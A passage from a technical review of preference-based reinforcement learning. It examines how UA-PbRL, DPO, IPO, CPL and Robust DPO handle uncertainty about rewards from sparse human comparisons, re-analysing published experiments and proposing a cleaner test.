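A CVaR policy is also cautious about randomness in the environment. The critic learns this randomness from recorded transitions, and it affects the distribution of returns. If an area of a maze sometimes throws the agent off course, returns from that area vary even when the reward of every step is known exactly. The policy will tend to avoid the area however many comparisons cover it, so its caution there does not by itself show that the reward model has captured confidence in the preferences.

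### An unknown reward or a random one

The researchers have also explained the uncertainty this design is meant to capture in different ways. In a workshop version, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined the same MAP objective, distributional reward model and CVaR policy. They attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds, which make preferences vary. A year later, they attributed it to the uneven number of comparisons. In *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, Miao, Xu and colleagues (2025) returned to differences between groups of users and again used a Beta prior.

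A Beta distribution with counts as parameters fits the explanation based on comparisons better. It describes uncertainty about a single chance of winning, so it narrows as labels accumulate. Even if people permanently disagree about B, 500 labels will concentrate its Beta distribution in a narrow range around 60%, because B's chance of winning is well known. The width of the distribution doesn't reveal the disagreement.

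*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations, explains that Bayesian methods mostly describe uncertainty about a fixed reward, whereas in many real settings the reward itself varies at random. Having few comparisons causes uncertainty about a fixed reward, but UA-PbRL represents this uncertainty as random variation, because its reward model draws a new reward each time.

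The difference matters over many steps because random variation in rewards partly cancels out, while a mistake about a fixed reward recurs at every step where the agent relies on it. Suppose a policy repeats an action 100 times without discounting, and the standard deviation of the action's reward is 0.1. The total has a standard deviation of 1 if each step's reward varies independently, but 10 if the reward is fixed and unknown.

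UA-PbRL's critic learns from one step at a time. It combines each sampled reward with the distribution for the next state, but doesn't track whether both depend on the same unknown quantity. It could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a long sequence of actions that people have rarely compared, even if the variance for every step is right. An ensemble avoids this problem if the program evaluates the whole sequence under one member at a time, because an overestimate by that member then affects every step.

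## Do uncertainty-aware rewards produce safer behaviour in experiments?

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with UA-PbRL spent much less time in dangerous areas than policies trained with the comparison methods. UA-PbRL's worst episodes usually went better, though its average rewards were sometimes slightly lower. The reason is less clear because, in the navigation tasks, the rarely compared segments come from the places where the environment is noisy, so a policy that avoids those segments also avoids the noise.

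### The navigation tasks

Each task offers a short route through a risky region and a longer one around it. Inside the region, the simulator disturbs the agent. In the Gridworlds, it replaces the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time. The other tasks have continuous movement and involve controlling a four-legged robot (Risky Ant), a robot made of three jointed segments (Risky Swimmer), or a ball that has to reach a goal in one of three mazes. In these tasks, the simulator adds normally distributed noise to the agent's next state.

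The researchers recorded policies that accept the risk and policies that avoid it. The disturbances make recordings of the risky route vary, so each risky segment gets few comparisons. In the first Gridworld, only about 1% of segments had more than 94 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues counted comparisons only in the Gridworlds, because segments rarely recur exactly in continuous tasks. They argue that the same principle applies to continuous tasks, but the evidence there is uneven in a different way. In Risky Ant, the 5,000 labelled pairs contain a million steps, while the 200 recordings they are drawn from contain at most 80,000. Each recorded step, risky or safe, therefore appears in a dozen or more comparisons on average. Risky steps have less evidence only in the sense that fewer other recordings resemble them.

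A program also generated the labels, which were biased towards risk. In the mazes, it marked the risky route as preferred 60% of the time. In Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer, it chose the segment with the higher true reward if the rewards differed by more than 10, and otherwise the one with more steps in the risky region. A policy that follows these labels closely will often enter the risky region, so the tasks test whether caution can outweigh the labels' mild bias towards risk.

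### Fewer violations, at a price

The researchers tested each policy in 100 episodes and repeated the training with four random seeds. They counted each step inside the risky region as a violation. The table compares three methods:

- Ordinary preference-based RL fits one reward model by maximum likelihood and trains the policy with Conservative Q-Learning.
- The cautious ensemble fits five reward models and trains a risk-averse policy.
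- UA-PbRL combines a learned prior, a distributional reward model and a policy that maximises the average return over the worst tenth of cases.

| Task | Ordinary | Cautious ensemble | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 272.7 ± 20.2 | 172.3 ± 19.7 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| Maze 2 | 121.2 ± 5.9 | 98.0 ± 16.1 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
| Maze 3 | 71.1 ± 71.7 | 53.7 ± 47.0 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |
| Risky Ant | 58.4 ± 4.9 | 51.2 ± 5.6 | 21.8 ± 3.9 |
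| Risky Swimmer | 332.9 ± 22.6 | 220.1 ± 28.6 | 113.6 ± 11.5 |

*Mean violations per episode, with standard deviations.*

UA-PbRL had the fewest violations on all five tasks, including in comparison with Contrastive Preference Learning, which learns a policy without a reward model. If the standard deviations describe variation between training runs, the differences in Maze 2, Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer are much too large to be due to chance, but those in Maze 3 could easily be. In Maze 1, UA-PbRL clearly beat the ordinary method, but its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because its own results varied so much.

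The paper doesn't state whether the four runs used different labels. If they all used the same ones, the standard deviations don't reflect chance differences in which rare segments were preferred, which is the kind of uncertainty the method is supposed to handle.

Avoiding the region lowered the mean reward in Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer. In Risky Ant, the mean was −1,896 with UA-PbRL, −1,815 with the ordinary method and −1,677 with the cautious ensemble. (The rewards are negative because the agent loses more at each step the further it is from the goal.) In the worst tenth of episodes, UA-PbRL did best, with −2,215 compared with −3,092 for the ordinary method and −2,592 for the ensemble. In Risky Swimmer, UA-PbRL's mean reward of −2,913 was the lowest of all seven methods and variants tested, but its reward in the worst tenth, −3,498, was the highest. In the mazes, avoiding the region reduced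 the mean reward little or not at all. In Maze 2, UA-PbRL's mean was about the same as the ordinary method's (65.4 and 63.2).

Whether UA-PbRL is better on the two robot tasks therefore depends on how much a user cares about bad episodes. In Risky Ant, a variant that combines the ordinary reward with a distributional critic had the highest average score, −1,583, but also the most violations, at 68.5 per episode.

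### Which part does the work?

Xu and colleagues also tested UA-PbRL with one part changed at a time. One variant replaces the learned prior with the fixed prior, which adds one win and one loss for every segment. Another keeps the learned prior but trains the policy to maximize expected return.

| Method | Prior | Policy | Violations, Risky Ant | Violations, Risky Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
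| Ordinary | None | Risk-neutral | 58.4 | 332.9 |
| UA-PbRL, neutral | Learned | Risk-neutral | 53.2 | 230.8 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform | Fixed | Risk-averse | 44.4 | 252.4 |
| UA-PbRL | Learned | Risk-averse | 21.8 | 113.6 |

Most of the gain in Risky Ant comes from combining the learned prior with the risk-averse policy. This makes sense if the reward model gives risky segments a wide distribution, because a risk-neutral policy ignores the width. But in Risky Swimmer, violations fell by almost a third even with the risk-neutral policy. The distributional critic can't explain much of this drop, since combining it with the ordinary reward still led to 316.7 violations. The learned reward model probably also gave the risky region a lower average reward.

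The effect of the learned prior is harder to explain. It halved the number of violations on both tasks, but in the running example the two priors give similar rewards to A (0.29 and 0.34) and almost identical ones to B. The learned prior may help because its network shares evidence among similar segments. It may also change how much spread remains when training ends, but the paper doesn't report the reward model's spread under the fixed prior, so we can't check this from the ablation. The variant with the fixed prior also had the lowest mean reward in Risky Ant, −2,060, so it may have learned a worse policy.

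The experiments lack a useful control, a single maximum-likelihood reward with the same risk-averse policy. The cautious ensemble comes closest, but it is unclear how cautious it was. Xu and colleagues define this method as having a risk-averse objective, but write in their discussion of the mazes that it pursues only expected reward.

The experiments in Risky Ant also varied how cautious the policy was by changing the percentage of worst cases over which it maximises the average return. At 100%, the average covers every case and the policy is risk-neutral.

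| Level | Mean violations | Mean reward | Reward in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53.2 | −1,768 | −2,635 |
| 20% | 30.1 | −1,993 | −2,539 |
| 10% | 21.8 | −1,896 | −2,215 |
| 5% | 19.1 | −2,084 | −2,420 |

Violations fell steadily as caution increased, so that result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. The improvement in the worst episodes is partly due to the setting, since at 20% UA-PbRL's worst-tenth reward was only slightly better than the cautious ensemble's −2,592. The researchers chose 10% for the other experiments to balance violations and reward, and they report no similar search for the ensemble.

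### Does the spread depend on the number of comparisons?

The Gridworlds show the reward model most directly, because Xu and colleagues publish its average reward and standard deviation for each square. In the first Gridworld, squares on the safe route average about −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.002, while those in the risky area average close to 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

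The averages are about right. Their difference adds up to roughly 0.4 over an eight-step segment, which is the Bradley-Terry reward gap for a 60% share of wins. The standard deviation is also correctly larger for the risky segments, since they had fewer comparisons.

Their size is harder to justify. If the errors at all eight steps of a safe segment had the same sign, its total reward would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. Even if people had compared a single pair all 5,000 times and split 60–40, the standard error of the reward gap would be 0.03. The model's uncertainty about the safe route is therefore smaller than the whole dataset can justify. This is to be expected, because its squared loss pushes the variance towards zero.

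The researchers then tested whether the spread reflects preference strength by raising the share of comparisons won by the risky route from 60% to 70% and 80%. The gap between the average rewards grew, but the difference in variance between the two areas stayed about the same. They concluded that the model's uncertainty comes mainly from the dataset.

The test is evidence against preference strength being the main source of the spread. It also agrees with the formula for the standard error, which rises by only 22% when the share of wins goes from 60% to 80% and the number of comparisons stays the same. However, neither the number of comparisons nor the noise changed between the three versions, so the result can't show which of them causes the spread. Collecting ten times as many labels on the same recordings would be more informative, because the spread should fall by about two thirds if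 it measures a lack of evidence.

### Noisy places and rarely compared places

A policy could avoid the risky region because the reward there is poorly known or because the agent's movements there are unpredictable. Either reason would produce the same low count of violations.

A risk-averse objective doesn't separate these reasons. Suppose a return is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ from randomness in the environment and an independent $\sigma_E$ from lack of knowledge. Its average over the worst tenth of cases is

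$$\text{CVaR}_{10\%} = \mu - 1.75\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

A route with aleatoric uncertainty $\sigma_A = 0.9$ and epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_E = 0.1$ gets the same score as one with these values swapped, about 1.6 below the mean. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) proves a result of this kind for offline RL with learned models of the environment. It presents the result as an advantage, since one objective then guards against both kinds of uncertainty. But this is a problem for an experiment meant to demonstrate awareness of sparse preferences, because the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

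Risk aversion can also keep an agent out of such a region when the reward is given rather than learned from preferences. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduced the version of Risky Ant on which Xu and colleagues based theirs. The recorded data included a reward for every step, and the region occasionally imposed a large penalty. Over 100 test episodes, a policy trained to maximise expected return spent 936 steps in the region, while a risk-averse one spent 348. In a simpler task with a moving point, the counts were 108 and 0.

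Caution about noise probably doesn't explain all of UA-PbRL's advantage. The cautious ensemble should also avoid unpredictable outcomes, but it had 51.2 violations in Risky Ant, compared with 21.8 for UA-PbRL. The rest of the advantage probably comes from UA-PbRL's reward model. But that model also learns from noisy recordings, and it may give segments a wide distribution because they are varied, even when they have many comparisons. In the abstract of their 2024 workshop version, Xu and colleagues describe the agent as avoiding states with "significant stochasticity" and don't mention rare comparisons.

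### Tasks with real human labels

The four tasks with human labels avoid part of this problem because the simulated robots move without random disturbances. Xu and colleagues used recordings of a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah from D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL datasets. The human preferences came from the public Uni-RLHF benchmark. The replay datasets contain the experience of a partly trained policy, and the mixed datasets combine expert and weaker behaviour.

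The tasks include random penalties for risky movement. At each step, the half-cheetah has a 10% chance of losing 70 points if it runs faster than a set speed. The walker has the same chance of losing 30 points if it tilts beyond a set angle. Steps beyond these limits count as violations.

| Dataset | Violations: ordinary | Cautious ensemble | UA-PbRL | Mean reward: ordinary | Cautious ensemble | UA-PbRL |
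|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, replay | 46.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 449 | 518 | 679 |
| Walker, mixed | 55.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 426 | 919 | 1,153 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | 83.4 | 44.1 | 17.1 | 31 | 260 | 384 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 105.5 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 553 | 536 | 551 |

UA-PbRL had the fewest violations on three of the four datasets and nearly tied with the ensemble on the fourth. Caution didn't noticeably reduce the mean reward on any of them, and on three it came with a clear increase. One reason is that the mean includes the penalties, which took an average of 7 points from the half-cheetah for each step above the speed limit.

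These are the most persuasive results for UA-PbRL. People labelled the original datasets, so their labels could not have reflected the added penalties. In the published algorithm, the policy also learns only from the reward model. The penalties therefore seem to matter only in the final test, and something else must have led the policy to move slowly and upright.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the rewards for high speeds and large angles are uncertain because both are rare in the recordings. They give no counts, and earlier work with these penalties casts doubt on the explanation. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) designed the penalties and applied them to datasets from medium and expert policies, where most of the recorded behaviour was in the penalised range. For the expert half-cheetah, that range began at a speed of 10, while the limit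 for the mixed dataset of Xu and colleagues is 6. Most of the expert recordings in that mixture should therefore exceed the limit, so fast running is unlikely to be rare there.

UA-PbRL still had fewer than half as many violations as the ordinary method on this dataset, so something other than rarity may be responsible. People may have disagreed about fast running, or the method may produce slower policies. It would help to know how often people compared fast segments and how well the policies did without the penalties.

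### The language-model test

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 human comparisons that prioritised safety in chatbot responses. They compared UA-PbRL with ordinary RLHF and distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores to reflect differences in criteria. GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm.

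| Method | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

*Share of prompts on which the fine-tuned model won.*

For Llama-3-8B, the percentages correspond to 166, 176 and 184 wins. UA-PbRL won on eight more prompts than distributional preference learning, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 11 points, so we can't tell from this test which method is better.

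Both methods answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more sensitive. Even then, a lead of eight prompts would be significant at the 5% level only if exactly one method won on no more than 12 of the 280 prompts. For TinyLlama, the lead is a single prompt. If the results were independent, detecting a true difference of 2.9 points with 80% probability would require about 4,400 prompts.

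UA-PbRL's lead over ordinary RLHF is larger, at 18 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 22 for TinyLlama. Neither difference is significant on its own if we treat the results as independent, but both favour UA-PbRL, so it probably has some advantage over RLHF on these prompts.

It is unclear whether this advantage comes from handling uncertainty. The researchers selected the 10,000 comparisons so that safe responses outnumbered harmful ones, because they expect harmful text to be rare and therefore uncertain. As in the navigation tasks, a model that avoids what is rare in such data also avoids what is harmful. If the dataset had contained few refusals, the same caution could have discouraged the model from refusing. The improvement also has limits. In the paper's one example response, the model trained with UA-PbRL declined to explain how to falsify passports but suggested asking on Quora or Reddit.

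### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would vary the noise and the number of comparisons independently. For example, a maze could have two equally long routes with the same true average return, each recorded 2,000 times. The experimenter would choose which segments to compare, rather than drawing them at random, so that one route is compared with a reference 5 times and the other 500 times. Each route would win 60% of its comparisons, so both would get the same maximum-likelihood reward.

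| Route 1 | Route 2 | Choice if only noise matters | Choice if only comparisons matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, 5 comparisons | Calm, 500 comparisons | Route 2 | Route 2 |
| Noisy, 500 comparisons | Calm, 5 comparisons | Route 2 | Route 1 |
| Calm, 5 comparisons | Calm, 500 comparisons | Either | Route 2 |
| Noisy, 500 comparisons | Calm, 500 comparisons | Route 2 | Either |

The published navigation tasks resemble the top row, where both explanations predict the same choice. Two calm routes would test UA-PbRL's central claim most cleanly, because they differ only in the number of comparisons. A choice between a noisy route with many comparisons and a calm route with few would show which kind of caution is stronger, and whether a policy can enter a more dangerous area because the safer one has too few labels.

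Each run should use new recordings and labels, and randomly assign the treatments to the sides of the maze. A policy with no real preference would still make the predicted choice in four out of four runs one time in 16, but in ten out of ten only one time in 1,024. The experiment should also include a single maximum-likelihood reward with the same risk-averse policy, and a bootstrapped ensemble. Another version could make one route worse but let it win its few comparisons by luck, since a measure of confidence is supposed to stop a policy from choosing such a route.

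The researchers could also run an easier test on the existing Risky Ant task. A program generates the labels, so they could add comparisons of risky segments until the data cover them as well as the safe ones. If scarce comparisons explain UA-PbRL's caution, its mean violations should then rise from 21.8 towards the cautious ensemble's 51.2.

### Replications and later work

The code for UA-PbRL is public, but there doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. In the closest follow-up, Miao and colleagues report good results on simulated and real robots. Two of the five authors also worked on UA-PbRL, and their method trains the policy without a reward model, so it doesn't test the distributional reward.

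The evidence that UA-PbRL makes behaviour safer comes almost entirely from the group that developed it. Other groups have worked on related problems without clearly testing the method. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) cites UA-PbRL. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the D4RL tasks with random penalties, but its method learns from demonstrations, and it compares the results with those of other methods that do the same.

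## Does learning the policy directly from preferences avoid the problem?

The usual direct methods don't avoid the problem. They fit the policy to the preference labels by maximum likelihood, just as the standard pipeline fits a reward, but they write the reward in terms of the policy's log-probabilities. Segments A and B still get equal scores, and C's score still has no upper limit.

### From a reward to a policy

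Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known direct method, DPO, for language models. It starts from the RLHF objective described above, with its penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty (the $1/\eta$ of the earlier formula), the best policy for a reward $R$ is, as before,

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\tau},$$

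where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the term cancels, and the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

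$$P = \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded labels under this formula, without a separate reward model or RL. Rafailov and colleagues call $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ the implicit reward and show that, under mild assumptions, writing rewards this way doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

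Learning the policy directly from preferences, as DPO does, gives the policy that ordinary RLHF would reach with a perfect optimiser. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that whenever a finite maximum-likelihood reward exists, DPO's best policy is the best policy for that reward. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

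Suppose A, B, C and the reference segment are four responses to one prompt, and the reference policy picks each equally often. DPO makes A and B each more likely than the reference segment by a factor of $1.5^{1/\tau}$, which is 58 at $\tau = 0.1$. If A's implicit reward were one standard error lower, the policy would pick A 160 times less often than the reference segment, whereas if B's were one standard error lower, it would still pick B 23 times more often. The DPO policy gives A and B the same probability, so it doesn't record this difference in uncertainty. Its probabilities show how strongly it favours a response, which is easy to mistake for how much evidence there is.

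### Judging regret instead of reward

DPO's derivation covers a single choice, such as one response to a prompt. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to sequences of actions, as in robotics. Its method, CPL, assumes that people compare two segments by their regret instead of their total reward. Regret is how much worse the actions were than the best available ones.

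The two assumptions can imply different preferences. If an agent earns a reward only on reaching a goal, a segment that moves towards the goal and one that moves away from it both have a total reward of 0. A person would probably prefer the first, which has lower regret.

The regret of a single action is its advantage with the sign reversed. CPL relies on a result from maximum-entropy RL, in which the agent also earns a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random. The advantage of an action under the best policy $\pi^\star$ is then exactly $\alpha\log\pi^\star(a|s)$. Putting this into the preference model gives

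$$P = \sigma\!\left(\sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^1|s_t^1) - \sum_t \gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^2|s_t^2)\right),$$

and CPL, like DPO, fits the policy by maximum likelihood. With unlimited data it recovers the best policy, provided that people's choices follow the regret model.

With limited data, many policies can fit the labels equally well. Hejna and colleagues point out that some of these policies assign high probability to actions that don't appear in the dataset. In the earlier two-step example, the recordings contain only "x then y" and "y then x", and people find them equally good. If we ignore discounting, a policy fits these labels under CPL as long as it picks x with the same probability at both steps. A policy that picks x 1% of the time therefore fits as well as one that picks it 99% of the time. The first nearly always produces "y then y" and the second "x then x", though nobody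 has recorded or judged either sequence.

Hejna and colleagues therefore add a regulariser that favours recorded actions. It selects one of the equally good fits but, like ordinary offline conservatism, doesn't account for how many comparisons support an action. Assuming that labels reflect regret instead of reward changes what they mean, but gives the policy no information about how many there were.

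### One-sided labels cancel the penalty

C's single win makes its maximum-likelihood reward diverge, and in DPO the policy diverges too. The loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely relative to the reference segment, so the best fit gives C a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0. Raising $\tau$ doesn't prevent this. The implicit reward is $\tau$ times the log-ratio, so if the labels push the reward towards infinity, the log-ratio also goes to infinity for any positive $\tau$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the penalty gets weaker as the preferences become more deterministic.

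This can happen even when the true preference isn't deterministic. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, it wins all of its first three comparisons about half the time. Language-model datasets usually contain one comparison per prompt, so nearly all their labels are one-sided. Only the similarity between prompts, as the network represents them, keeps the policy from fitting each label as if it were certain.

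Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that ordinary RLHF is often less affected because, in practice, designers regularise its reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Suppose this keeps C's reward at 3. The RL step then multiplies C's probability relative to the reference segment by 20 with $\tau = 1$, but by only 2.7 with $\tau = 3$. The penalty still works because the reward is finite. DPO has no intermediate step at which the reward could stay finite, though stopping training early has a similar effect.

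They also ran a small experiment with three actions and one comparison for each pair, in which the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO ended up always picking the first action at every value of $\tau$ they tried.

### A finite target

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the probability that a person prefers the policy's response to one from the dataset, with the same penalty for leaving the reference policy. A probability can't exceed 1, so no label can outweigh the penalty completely. In practice, IPO minimises a squared loss. If $h$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for each label is

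$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 .$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but IPO's loss is lowest when $h$ is exactly $1/(2\tau)$. If one of two responses always wins and the reference policy picks both equally often, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.1$, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

For a segment with $w$ wins in $m$ comparisons with the reference, setting the derivative of the summed loss to zero gives

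$$h = \frac{1}{2\tau}\cdot\frac{2w-m}{m}.$$

| Segment | Wins | DPO log-ratio at $\tau=1$ | IPO log-ratio at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0.405 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 of 500 | 0.405 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 of 1 | no finite value | 0.5 |
| Unbeaten segment | 200 of 200 | no finite value | 0.5 |

IPO fixes C's infinite score, but not the problem with A and B. Only the share of wins enters the formula, so the number of comparisons cancels again. C still ranks first, tied with a segment that won all 200 of its comparisons.

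A fixed target can also leave the trained policy favouring the worse response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO adds the same margin to the reference policy's log-ratio for every pair. If the reference policy favours the worse response by a log-ratio of 3 and the margin is 1, the trained policy still favours it by 2.

### Loss curvature and coverage

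*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and several related methods together. It bounds the gap between the learned policy and the one that minimises the expected loss for every possible pair of responses. The bound depends on curvature and coverage.

Curvature matters because training never reaches the exact minimum. If the average loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum and the curvature is at least $c$, the mean squared error of the fitted gaps between responses is at most $2\epsilon/c$. A flat loss therefore allows large errors. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap grows.

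The coverage condition resembles that of Zhan and colleagues. It requires the squared error on the responses the ideal policy would give to be at most a constant times the squared error on the responses in the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the two losses on TL;DR, a standard task in which a model writes short summaries. They started from a 770-million-parameter model already trained on human-written summaries. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the new summaries with the starting model's. With the logistic loss, the summaries improved until about step 2,000 and then became much worse. With the squared loss, they improved at a similar rate at first and stayed good.

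| At the end of training | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in log-ratio | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature of the loss | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

With the logistic loss, the same shortfall in training allows a squared error about 3,000 times larger on the scale of the implicit reward. At the $\tau = 0.1$ used for DPO, a gap of 73.2 is an implicit reward difference of 7.3, which corresponds to a 99.9% chance that people prefer the labelled summary. No set of single human judgments justifies that much certainty. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries both fell sharply, so the model was moving probability to text outside the dataset.

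These results fit the theory well, though they come from one task and one automated judge. They don't show that IPO measures confidence. Its squared loss makes the fitted policy more stable but adds no evidence for it. The loss has a curvature of 2 for every label, so the total is 10 for A, 1,000 for B and 2 for C. As with the Fisher information, this total reflects the number of comparisons, but the program discards it.

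Learning the policy directly also doesn't help with responses that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best policy if the data cover every response that the reference policy can give. They also give an example with three responses in which people compare only two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the third's probability free. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO can both fail badly under such partial coverage. RLHF has an advantage here because it computes its penalty on fresh responses sampled during training, which keeps the policy from giving responses that the reference policy never would. These fresh responses need no human labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid method from *The Importance of Online Data*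 that trains with DPO on stored labels and adds a penalty computed on fresh samples.

### Pessimism after training

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) bring the number of comparisons back. Their method, Robust DPO, gives each action $a$ in state $s$ an uncertainty radius $\kappa(s,a)$ and assumes that the true reward lies within that distance of the estimate. It then looks for the policy that does best under the worst rewards in this range. The worst case for any policy is that every reward is as low as allowed, so the solution is

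$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}(a|s)\; e^{-\kappa(s,a)/\tau}.$$

A program can therefore train an ordinary DPO policy first and make it pessimistic afterwards by multiplying its probabilities by this factor.

The radius comes from a weighted graph Laplacian $L$ like the one described earlier, with the number of comparisons of each pair as the weight:

$$\kappa(s,a) = \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{e_a^\top L^{\dagger} e_a}.$$

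Here $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 for action $a$ and 0 elsewhere, $L^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $L$, and $\rho$ sets the overall size. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\rho$, the true rewards lie within these ranges with high probability. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that rewards are bounded and that comparisons connect all the actions in a state.

The table shows the method applied to the running example with a uniform reference policy, $\tau = 1$, $\sqrt{\rho} = 2$ and an upper limit that keeps C's reward at 1.

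| Segment | DPO policy | Radius | Robust DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 0.84 | 24% |
| B | 22% | 0.55 | 32% |
| C | 40% | 1.52 | 22% |
| Reference | 15% | 0.55 | 22% |

B moves from a tie for second place to first, and C drops from first to third. A method that answers the objection to maximum-likelihood rewards should behave this way.

We chose $\sqrt{\rho} = 2$ ourselves, but the theorem requires a much larger value. For four actions with rewards between −1 and 1 and a 95% guarantee, it gives a $\sqrt{\rho}$ of about 25 if its unspecified constant is 1. B's radius would then be about 7, even though no two rewards can differ by more than 2. Anyone who uses the method has to pick a smaller radius and give up the guarantee.

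Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with risky and safe actions, where most of the comparisons involved only a few actions. Robust DPO earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and committed 73% fewer violations. They report no margin of error or number of runs for these figures. They also doubled the randomness of the environment for the test, so avoiding risky actions would have helped regardless of why the policy avoided them, as in the experiments with UA-PbRL.

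Their language-model test doesn't use the radius. With one comparison per prompt, each graph connects only two responses, and the radius for any other response is undefined. The researchers instead computed an ambiguity score from how strongly the trained model favoured one response over the other, which doesn't measure the amount of evidence. Accuracy on held-out preferences stayed at 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to about 67%. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew from 22.0 to 23.1 at the strongest setting, which is odd because the method is meant to make the model less confident.

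### A prior on the policy

A direct method can also use a Beta prior. Miao and colleagues' Diff-UAPA does this for diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Like CPL, Diff-UAPA assumes that people judge regret. It also assumes that labels arrive from one group of users after another, and at each stage it computes a MAP estimate of the policy from the new labels and a Beta prior.

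In DPO's formula at $\tau = 1$, one extra win and one extra loss for each segment would turn the log-ratios into the MAP rewards calculated earlier. Because these are all finite, the penalty for leaving the reference policy works again, but C still ranks first and the result is a single policy with no measure of uncertainty. A diffusion policy produces varied actions, but that variety doesn't measure uncertainty about people's preferences.

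The Diff-UAPA experiments vary the mix of human preferences, so they are more about disagreement between groups than scarce comparisons. *RoDiF* (2026) addresses a third problem in diffusion policies, wrong labels, and reports good performance when 30% of the labels are corrupted.

### Where could a confidence estimate enter?

Most of the remedies for a reward model have a counterpart in direct methods.

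| Stage | With a reward model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the labels | Add a prior to the reward's likelihood | Add a prior to the policy's likelihood |
| After the fit | Compute standard errors or train several reward models | Do the same for the implicit reward, using several policies |
| Choosing the behaviour | Run RL on a penalised reward or with a cautious objective | Multiply the policy's probabilities by a penalty factor |

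In one-step problems, DPO can be as cautious as learning a reward and then running RL. Subtracting $\kappa$ from a reward before RL gives exactly the same policy as multiplying DPO's probabilities by $e^{-\kappa/\tau}$.

Over many steps, the reward model has a clear advantage. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, and people have rarely compared any of the actions in the second one. RL on a penalised reward lowers the value of the actions in the second room, and therefore the value of entering it. Robust DPO treats each state separately. If all the actions in the second room have the same radius, the factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so it neither changes how the agent behaves there nor discourages it from entering.

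Regret labels help only partly. A person who compares the two doors considers what lies behind them, but regret is defined on the assumption that the agent will act well afterwards. An agent with few labels for the second room may act badly there.

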